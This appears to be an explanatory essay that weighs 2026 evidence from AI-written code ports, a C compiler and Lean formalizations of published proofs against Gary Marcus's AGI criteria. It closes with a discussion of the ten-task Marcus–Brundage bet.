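But a proof only shows that the code matches the specification, and the specification can be wrong. Verification exposed about 150 errors in seL4's specification and about 150 more in its design. The proof also relies on assumptions, including that the assembly code, the hardware and the compiler are correct, so the developers still run tests. Where a proof does apply, it can be very effective. The seL4 project's website quotes Csmith's creators on CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof. In 2011, they reported using about six years of processor time to test a development version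 without finding any mistranslated programs.

Even seL4 would not meet Marcus's criterion. The verified part is shorter than 10,000 lines, and experts wrote its specification in formal language.

AI could greatly reduce the labor of verification, most of which goes into writing proofs. In his letter, Marcus complained that deep learning had no tools for writing verifiable code, and thought Musk would probably need them to win. But an AI can write a program along with a proof that it is correct, and a proof assistant can check the proof, so meeting this criterion doesn't require verifying or trusting the neural network itself. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed a check of this kind, so difficult formal proofs are no longer beyond AI.

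The specification would be a bigger obstacle. An AI would have to translate a hotel owner's wishes into a formal specification, and the owner couldn't read it to check that it describes the right booking system. Proving that the code meets the specification wouldn't reveal a mistake in that translation. About a third of the errors that verification exposed in seL4 were in a specification written by experts who knew exactly what they wanted.

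### Two large translations

The largest programs that AI wrote in 2026 include two ports, which are translations of an existing program into another language. One was a port of Bun, which developers use to run and package JavaScript programs and which consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig programmers must make sure that each piece of memory is released once, and only when nothing else needs it. Mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes. Sumner chose Rust for the port because its compiler rejects most code with such mistakes, which provides a small part of what a full proof would.

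Before translating Bun, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours agreeing on how to translate common patterns, and Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, as many as 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448 files. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning. One reviewer noticed that the new code released some memory while another component was still using it, even though the code had compiled without errors. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the procedure rather than correcting the code by hand.

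Sumner merged the port once it had passed all of Bun's own tests, which make more than a million separate checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. The port cost about $165,000 in computing, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year to do it.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the feature worked during development but broke in the released version. In another, Claude used 64 as a temporary value where the old program had 2,048, left a note to replace it later, and never did. This cut the number of long file names that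 Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

GitHub's port was even larger. Its programming assistant, Copilot, relies on a program that runs AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, used such agents to rebuild this program as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in three and a half months. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, wrote that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work cost about $120,000 and took three weeks of Toub's time. It also reports his estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

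Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers the popular description of the rewrite as the work of "one engineer" true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed it and wrote the connections to other programs. He adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. The team replaced the old program in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). By late August, GitHub (2026) was telling users that Copilot's command-line tool ran on the new version.

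Both ports are impressive, but they don't test the part of Marcus's criterion that involves a non-expert. When an agent was unsure what the new program should do, it could check what the old one did. Engineer's Codex says this is why rewrites suit agents so well, but adds that agents still tend to miss the old program's hidden behavior. When a program is built from scratch, people often discover what they want only by trying it.

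### A compiler written from scratch

Anthropic's C compiler comes closer to what Marcus asked for. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, tested the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Sixteen copies of the model wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so they were not just gluing libraries together.

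Carlini's request was fairly short. He wanted a compiler written from scratch that was compatible with GCC, supported several types of processor and could compile the Linux kernel. He specified some of the internal design but not how to carry it out. He put most of his effort into the tests, which he thought had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler test suites and had the agents try to compile well-known programs.

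When compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down while working on different files.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. But it relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it produced slow code. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations, but new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

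The compiler did worse on random tests than on the standard ones. In an early check that Regehr (2026) describes, it mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith. Regehr, whose research group created Csmith, then searched for bugs himself with a similar tool. One program the compiler mistranslated did little more than divide a number of about 3.4 billion by three. He cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, neither tool found another mistranslation in about 200,000 attempts.

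This implies, with 95% confidence, that the repaired compiler fails on fewer than one in 67,000 programs of the kinds that these tools generate. This bound doesn't cover other kinds of program, and Regehr had no doubt that more bugs remained. He described the 11 bugs as basic errors that a serious compiler would not contain, and that people make when they haven't read the definition of C closely. He also thought that many programmers could not have written a compiler this capable in six months. The fixes are also encouraging, because all Codex needed from him was the short failing programs, plus GCC and LLVM to compare against.

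| Marcus's wording | Bun | Copilot's agent software | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 lines | Yes, about 780,000 | Yes, over 800,000 | Yes, about 100,000 |
| Bug-free | No | Not shown | No |
| Reliably | One program | One program | One program |
| From a plain-language request or a non-expert | No, from the old program, with its creator supervising | No, from the old program, with engineers supervising | Partly, from an expert's short request |
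| Not glued together from libraries | Yes, but a translation | Yes, but a translation | Yes |

### Comparing the defect rates

The bug counts for these programs give rough defect rates, which can be used in the formula to estimate the chance that 10,000 lines of similar code would have no bugs. Bun's old version is a useful comparison because Sumner reports that the new release fixes 128 bugs that were still in the old one.

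| Program | Known bugs | Bugs per 1,000 lines | Chance of none in 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, after testing but before verification | 160 | 21 | Practically zero |
| Bun's last version in Zig | 128 | 0.24 | 9% |
| Claude's C compiler | 11 | 0.11 | 33% |
| Bun in Rust, new bugs only | 19 | 0.024 | 78% |

These figures depend heavily on how hard people looked for bugs, so the much lower rates for AI may not mean that it writes cleaner code than people do. To complete the proof, seL4's developers had to find every place where the code departed from the specification, while the other counts include only bugs that someone happened to notice. Regehr was looking for one kind of error. The 19 new bugs in Bun exclude any that Claude copied from the old version, and Sumner counted them less than two months after merging the port. The true rates for the AI-written programs must be higher,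 though nobody knows by how much.

Even Bun's 78% falls short of the 90% that a fairly reliable programmer would need. But it is much better than the old version's 9%, so Claude evidently added bugs at a much lower rate than they had built up before.

A low average number of bugs is not enough for security, because attackers search for the rare case that breaks a program. After the port, Sumner's team had AI review Bun's security in 11 rounds and fixed the problems found. The team also set up a program that runs day and night, feeding unusual input to the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion attempts, this had led to about 15 fixes. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves.

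### Without an old program to copy

Engineers at OpenAI used Codex to build a software product from an empty folder. After five months it had about a million lines of code. The agents had no human-written program to follow, so this is better evidence than a port that AI can write large new programs. But three professional engineers directed the work every day, and they and the agents made roughly 1,500 separate changes. The project therefore doesn't show that a non-expert, such as a hotel owner describing a booking system, could get the same result.

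Microsoft has published figures on more routine work. Over ten months, GitHub's coding agent proposed 878 changes to the core of .NET, a widely used set of programming tools, and the developers accepted 535 of them, or 61%. The accepted changes added an average of about 180 lines. These figures don't measure how often the agent's code had bugs, because developers may reject a change that is unnecessary or in the wrong style, and may accept one that contains bugs. Still, experienced engineers did not accept nearly four in ten proposals, even though most were probably tiny compared with a 10,000-line program. The figures cover a period of rapid improvement, and the newest models would very likely do better.

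In all of these projects, experts decided what to build and whether the result was good enough. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, studied Claude's compiler and thought AI was automating the writing of code, which would make design and judgment matter more. If he is right, the non-expert user in Marcus's criterion may be a bigger obstacle than the 10,000 lines. The AI would have to supply the judgment itself, by asking the right questions and devising tests for needs the user never mentioned.

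### A verdict on the code criterion

On the strict reading, AI has not met this criterion. No system has shown that it can repeatedly produce 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and all the programs people have examined closely had bugs. Human programmers don't meet this standard either. Only a proof could establish that a program has no bugs, and only if the specification was correct.

On the lenient reading, which allows as many bugs as a professional would leave after testing, Claude Fable 5 probably meets the criterion for ordinary programs such as a booking system. Sumner used a pre-release version of it for much of the Bun port, which was almost 80 times as long as Marcus requires and introduced few known bugs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler ten times as long as required from a short request, and a C compiler is much harder to get right than most business software.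 A non-expert user can also try out a booking system and point out what is wrong with it, which Marcus's wording permits.

This verdict is less certain than those on films and novels, because the best results came from projects with excellent tests and an expert in charge. A judge could settle the question by giving requests from 30 small-business owners to both Claude and professional programmers, then having the same testers spend equal time looking for bugs in both sets of programs. If Claude's programs did worse, it would most likely be because Claude had misunderstood what the owners wanted.

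## Turning published proofs into machine-checkable form

Marcus's last criterion requires AI to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The AI doesn't have to discover the proofs, because mathematicians have already published them. But mathematicians write for one another and leave out much that a computer needs.

Mathematicians call this conversion formalization. It produces code for a proof assistant. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the one most mathematicians use is Lean.

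### A two-line proof in Lean

Two odd numbers always add up to an even number. A textbook might prove this in two lines:

> Write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1.
> Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even.

In Lean, the theorem and its proof could look like this:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a + 1) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
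  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines contain the statement that if *m* and *n* are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and each is one more than twice some number, then *m* + *n* is twice some number *c*. The other three lines are the proof. Two of them name the numbers doubled in *m* and *n* as *a* and *b*, and the last gives *a* + *b* + 1 as the value of *c*.

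The textbook didn't specify the kind of numbers or define "odd" and "even". It also skipped the algebra between (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) and 2(a + b + 1), which involves removing brackets, reordering the terms and taking out a common factor. Each of these steps depends on a rule of arithmetic. Here a built-in procedure called omega fills in the steps.

Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks the finished proof. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explains that only the kernel has to be trustworthy, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an unreliable AI wrote the proof. This suits language models, which can write code and revise it using Lean's error messages until the kernel accepts the proof.

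### What makes published proofs hard to convert

Research papers skip much larger steps than the textbook did, and some contain mistakes, which can't be repaired if the theorem itself is false. When Andrew Wiles first submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, it had an error that he needed a former student's help to repair (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

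AI can at least be good at noticing such flaws. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave a company's formalization tool an exposition that language models had written for him. The tool not only failed to follow one of the claims but produced an example that showed it was false. Buzzard, who tells the story in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, had read the exposition without spotting the error. (Xena is his blog about formalization.)

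Many papers also use concepts that nobody has yet defined in Lean. Its main library, Mathlib, has more than two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics, but much less of current research. In February 2026, Commelin and Buzzard (2026) discussed a survey of about 250 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals. The survey found a great many missing definitions that each came up a few times, rather than the few common ones Buzzard had hoped for, so no short list of additions would have solved the problem. By August, according to Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, his team had written Lean statements, without proofs, for the theorems of about 20% of the papers published in the *Annals* since 2020.

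Cabannes (2026), in *AutoformBench*, found that this obstacle also matters most for AI. Mathematicians wrote the statements of 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources in Lean, and the AI had to convert the ordinary proofs. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and intermediate results.

The most dangerous problem is that a formal statement, like a program's specification, can be wrong without the kernel detecting it. If someone had used the same letter for both odd numbers in the example above, Lean would have accepted a proof that adding an odd number to itself gives an even number, which is true but isn't the intended theorem.

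Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a subtler example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. But a statement that is true but too weak can still be proved, so someone who understands the mathematics has to read it to catch the error.

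That can be a lot of reading. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

### Human projects and the first language models

Thakker (2026) writes in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* that formalizing a page of a textbook used to take about 40 hours. At that rate, a 30-page paper would take 1,200 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work, and research papers are usually harder to formalize than textbooks.

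People therefore reserved formalization for special cases. Thomas Hales had proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the densest possible, and wanted to convince others that his proof was right. He and his team finished a formal version in 2014, after more than a decade, using proof assistants older than Lean. Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs, and volunteers finished checking it in Lean in 2022. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that all such projects needed teams to fill in the details.

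Language models could do very little of this work when Marcus made his offer. In May 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues reported that a model had correctly translated the statements of about a quarter of a set of high-school competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Translating the proofs in research papers is much harder.

### Gauss and sphere packing

In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had finished formalizing the strong prime number theorem in three weeks. The theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given size and bounds the error. The code has about 25,000 lines, with some 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss did the work of many volunteers, but it was not yet converting a paper on its own. Experts helped plan the proof and reviewed its most important parts, which Math, Inc. calls "targeted human scaffolding".

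It came closer with sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in eight dimensions in 2016 and later, with colleagues, in 24. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss completed the last stages in February 2026. The team had expected to need another six months, according to Math, Inc. (2026).

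Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on the project, told Scientific American that "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else", and that Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. This is very nearly what Marcus said AI would not be able to do. But Gauss could search for other papers when it needed them, and the team had just formalized a closely related proof. Poiroux also said that many areas of mathematics still lacked the building blocks, and that Gauss could not formalize proofs there.

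### From a fantasy to 11 days

AI got past much of that obstacle in the summer of 2026 by writing the missing building blocks itself. In May, ChatGPT had found a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The argument relied on a theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Within a week, a system from the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the new argument, but it assumed the older theorem without proving it. A month later Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, guided the company's model Sol to a complete formalization, including a proof of the older theorem. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, whereas Mathlib's contributors had taken nine years to write 2.3 million. Sol's code includes hard results from global class field theory, and Buzzard wrote that formalizing that theory had seemed like a fantasy in 2025.

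Fermat's Last Theorem was a bigger test. Buzzard had a £1 million grant to work on it for five years, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. A team of Claude agents started on the whole proof on 7 August 2026 and finished on 17 August. Anthropic reports that they worked largely autonomously and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. They used Prove2Me, a platform that arranges the statements in a tree so many agents can prove different branches at once. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, says it also tracks which theorems depend on which.

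Buzzard checked the more than 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he confirmed that the proof was complete and wrote that, as far as he could tell, it faithfully followed the early literature, especially a 1995 exposition. He thought mathematicians learned essentially nothing from it about Fermat's Last Theorem, which nearly all of them already believed, but a great deal about what AI could formalize. By his account, the agents had worked through thousands of pages of literature. At 40 hours a page, 3,000 pages would take one person about 60 years.

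The agents didn't convert every paper exactly as written. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI to compare parts of the code with the papers and found that some intermediate results covered only the special case needed for Fermat's theorem, while others used different definitions. This is good mathematics, but if a judge had asked for one of those papers instead, the code might not contain its main theorem in full.

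| Theorem | System | Lines of Lean | Time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem (2025) | Gauss | 25,000 | 3 weeks | Experts helped plan and review |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (2026) | Gauss | 120,000 | 2 weeks | The published paper |
| Erdős counterexample (2026) | Sol | 1.2 million | 3 weeks | An OpenAI employee steered |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | Claude | 13 million | 11 days | Little |

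On 9 November, Anthropic's researchers announced that teams using Claude Fable 5.2 could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. That month, Axiom Math announced four large formalizations. One was the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. A system that can repair that many errors in one project can evidently handle the ordinary flaws in the literature.

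The classification also shows how hard it is to check a theorem's statement. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's theorem says, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom had proved the theorem. The theorem lists every finite simple group, so if Axiom had defined one wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

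In May 2026 Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine called the results "riddled with errors". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn that a rushed attempt to formalize everything could do lasting damage. Much of their concern is about building a library that people can use. Marcus asked only for a form "suitable for symbolic verification", so ugly code counts as long as it proves the right theorem. Anthropic's Fermat code would qualify, although Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib would not accept it in its present form.

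### Ordinary research papers

Mathematicians who formalize their own papers are a better guide to whether AI can convert arbitrary proofs than famous theorems, which companies choose carefully and spend heavily on. Mitchell Taylor, who by his own account was probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in 2025, started formalizing papers with a collaborator in February 2026. Within a month they had used language models to formalize two of their joint papers. By November more than a dozen people in their research community had done the same, including one who had never used Lean before March and had since produced several million lines.

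According to Taylor, the job was difficult in February and the code was extremely poor, but over the next nine months the job became much easier and the code much better. He now offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. He estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that the formal versions of his papers were correct.

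The people in these cases knew the papers very well and sometimes guided the AI's definitions and statements. They could have explained vague sentences that a stranger to the paper could not. They also chose which papers to try, and Taylor doesn't say how many attempts failed. Still, ordinary users with standard subscriptions were converting research papers into machine-checkable form, something even specialists had rarely attempted a few years earlier.

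### Proofs that AI found itself

Many of the best-known formal proofs of 2026 are of theorems that AI proved first. Marcus's criterion is about proofs already in the literature, which are harder to formalize in some ways. A model that formalizes its own proof can choose a route that uses definitions already in the library. If a step is hard to formalize, the model can look for another, and if the whole proof fails, it can move on to a different problem.

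Harmonic's Aristotle is known mainly for work of this kind. In January 2026 researchers reported using it with GPT-5.2 to find, formalize and check a proof of a problem Erdős had posed in 1975. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists solutions to Erdős's problems among that month's milestones. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a system that solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. A simpler program that only alternated between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest. The system's success rate of under 3% measures discovery, so it is weak evidence of how well the system could convert an existing proof.

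OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had posed. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

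By Xena's count, 290 theorems have Lean code, but in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard had the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. The 45% is therefore not a success rate. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, and a complete formalization would have exposed the mistake.

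Buzzard proposed four questions about AI-written Lean code: whether the statement matches the original, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean. Such an exploit is a real possibility, since Lean's kernel had a bug of this kind in 2026.

An occasion to use them came eight days later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function that encodes how the primes are distributed. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens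 of people had compiled the code. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

AI also formalized the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September with a complete Lean version. Thakker reports that the verification took 17 hours, far too little time for people to have written the Lean version by hand.

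Neither case directly meets Marcus's criterion, because in neither did an AI convert a published proof into machine-checkable form. The Riemann proof is still relevant evidence. A mathematician whom Torres cites says it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so Claude must have formalized a great deal of published mathematics that Mathlib lacks. However, Claude could choose which results to use and in what form, and Alpöge guided it for months.

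### The 20-paper test

The 2024 bet between Marcus and Brundage includes a more direct test of the same criterion. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the criterion would work and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the challenge. Marcus and Brundage adopted the resulting version, which requires the AI to formalize 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and to succeed with all of them.

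The papers may quote only theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The limit was still to be announced. This condition removes much of the difficulty that Cabannes identified, and makes the test easier as the libraries grow. It also raises the question of whether a library written by AI counts, which hardly mattered in 2024. If it does, many more papers are eligible, but the judges may have to rely on definitions that no expert has checked.

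Requiring a perfect score makes the test much harder than it looks. If a system has an independent probability *p* of succeeding on each paper, it succeeds on all 20 with probability *p*²⁰.

| Success rate per paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 96.6% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

A system that just reached Manifold's 75% threshold would almost certainly fail. Even one that is right 95% of the time would fail about two times in three, though it would be very useful to mathematicians.

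Errors in the papers could also decide the result. If one paper in 100 has a false main theorem, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 does, and no system could formalize its proof. The judges have final discretion, so they could and should replace such a paper. Twenty successes out of 20 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system's true success rate is above 86%, so a pass wouldn't prove near-perfect reliability.

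No AI developer has published a result on this test. It would be easy to run now, since the judges would only need to draw the papers at random and have specialists read the 20 formal statements.

### Has any system met the proof criterion?

No system has met this criterion if it is read strictly, as covering every published proof. Some published proofs contain errors that can't be repaired, and nobody has shown that an AI can convert all the correct ones, including those in areas where Lean has few definitions.

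On the lenient reading, which covers most correct proofs in ordinary papers, Claude Fable 5.2 very probably meets the criterion. In 30 hours it can formalize a proof that rests on thousands of pages of published mathematics, and most papers are far shorter and easier. People with ordinary subscriptions to leading models are already formalizing their own research. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem were copies of one model, so a team of them shouldn't count as several systems.

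The case is stronger here than for films, novels or code, because a computer can check the rest once someone has confirmed the statement. But the evidence lacks a success rate on papers that nobody selected in advance. Fable 5.2 could fail the 20-paper test and still do better than any specialist, since few people can formalize papers outside their own field.

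## The ten-task bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024, two and a half years after Musk ignored his offer, Marcus signed a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years there, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness. He expected very rapid progress but wasn't sure it was a good thing. According to Marcus and Brundage, he thought there should be "brakes".

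The two men listed ten tasks. Brundage wins the bet if AI can do at least eight of them by the deadline.

### The stakes and the judges

Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins. Because Brundage is risking ten times as much as Marcus, the stakes favor him only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

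In a later update, they explained that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. That is fair, since Marcus would have welcomed these odds whether he put his chance of winning at 20% or 99%.

Both men also promised to give away their stakes whoever wins, so the winner gets to choose where all $22,000 goes. This doesn't change the break-even point. Brundage could have given $20,000 to his favorite charity without betting, and the bet sends more there on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. But the odds become a weaker guide to what he believes, because he will give away $20,000 whether he wins or loses. The two men said they wanted to contribute to public discussion, not to make money.

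A panel chosen by mutual agreement will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months, so the verdict might not come until well into 2028. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if no company has tried it, for example because it wouldn't be profitable. This helps Brundage with tasks such as following a film, but not much with scientific discovery, because judges can hardly credit AI with a discovery that nobody has made.

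The bet rules out ten completely separate systems, but Marcus and Brundage allowed some tailoring because nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay without ever having seen a film.

### Which tasks carried over from 2022

Four of the ten tasks come from the 2022 offer. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and all other physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

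| Task | 2022 offer | 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them | The same for an unseen mainstream film, without reading reviews; also follow plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize the film without spoilers or inventions |
| Novel | Reliably answer questions, going beyond the literal text | The same for new mainstream novels, without reading reviews; the inferences are ones that would be clear to ordinary people |
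| Kitchen | Cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen | None |
| Code | Reliably write more than 10,000 bug-free lines from a plain-language request | Almost the same wording |
| Proofs | Convert arbitrary published proofs into checkable form | The same wording, with a footnote that defines a test on 20 papers |
| Biographies and obituaries | None | Write engaging ones without obvious inventions |
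| Video games | None | Master the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Legal briefs | None | Write cogent, persuasive ones without inventing any cases |
| Books | None | Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement |
| Screenplays | None | Write Oscar-caliber ones with little or no human involvement |
| Discoveries | None | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement |

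The new wording for films and novels deals with contamination but makes the film task harder. A model that explains every character's motives but makes up one minor event in its summary would fail, and a model that misses the jokes might also fail.

Films can be ambiguous, too. One reader of the announcement had just spent part of the holidays arguing about how far the audience of *The Sound of Music* is meant to see Baroness Schraeder as a Nazi sympathizer. People who had seen the film more than five times couldn't agree. Marcus replied that he didn't expect machines to be magic. If he were a judge, he would accept an answer that called the question hard and gave considerations on each side.

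Marcus and Brundage thought that ordinary adults could do the first four tasks on their list (films, novels, biographies and obituaries, and video games), that legal briefs and code took experts, and that the other four tasks would be hard even for the most capable people alive. Some of this grading is odd. They later amended the obituary task to require the length and quality of obituaries in *The New York Times*, which few ordinary adults could manage. They also put converting proofs in the hardest group, next to Nobel-level discovery, though of the four tasks from 2022 it now has the strongest evidence of AI success.

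### Why three failures are enough to beat Brundage

Under the 2022 offer, Musk's side could have won with two failures out of five. Brundage can also win with at most two failures, but out of ten tasks, and three of the ten require work good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. If AI fails at all three, Brundage loses even if it completes the other seven.

The bet includes prize-level tasks because Marcus and Brundage combined two of Marcus's earlier lists, one of criteria for AGI and one of criteria for intelligence on a par with leading humans. A typical person doesn't write prize-winning books, so a system could be AGI in the sense Marcus used in 2022 and still fail all three of these tasks.

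For Brundage to win, AI must do at least one of the three prize-level tasks if it does all seven of the others, two if it does six, and all three if it does only five. Even if AI is certain to do the other seven, Brundage needs a 91% chance that it does at least one prize-level task. If the three are independent and equally hard, each has to be about 55% likely. That rises to about 73% if the other seven are only 95% likely each.

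The tasks are not really independent, but Brundage still needed to be very confident about abilities that no AI had shown by the end of 2024.

### Whether Brundage gave away too much

In *Links for January 2025*, Scott Alexander argued that Brundage had accepted terms that were too favorable to Marcus. Several readers of the announcement agreed. One thought success at the prize-level tasks would show something well beyond AGI and close to superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Another asked to join the bet on Marcus's side, even if AI needed only six or seven tasks to win.

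Forecasters on Metaculus also favored Marcus. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered a question about the bet gave him an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet has an expected loss of $16,260 (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000). The site's users were also nearly sure that AI would meet at least three of the 2022 criteria, so they expected Marcus to be wrong about the original list but win the new bet.

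If AI does seven of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will win, but the result will be much closer to what Brundage expected. People may still treat the win as proof that Marcus was right about AI.

The research and consulting firm Forrester made a similar complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, published in September 2026. It said that several of the ten tasks described superintelligence, and accused Marcus of shifting the debate to them. But he and Brundage had fixed the tasks 20 months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model Forrester was discussing, so he did not raise the bar in response to it. Forrester's own bar is low, since it counts Astra as AGI for being effective within a specific domain under close supervision. That leaves out most of what people mean by "general".

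There is also a good case for the terms. Brundage was betting on something stronger than AGI as most people define it. *2025 in AI predictions* records his 2025 forecast of, "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". Someone who believes that should expect AI to write an excellent screenplay, and a bet on easier tasks would not have tested the belief. Brundage also won some concessions. None of the tasks requires a robot, the judges can count a task that is merely feasible, and the proof test uses only papers whose background is already in formal libraries or close to them.

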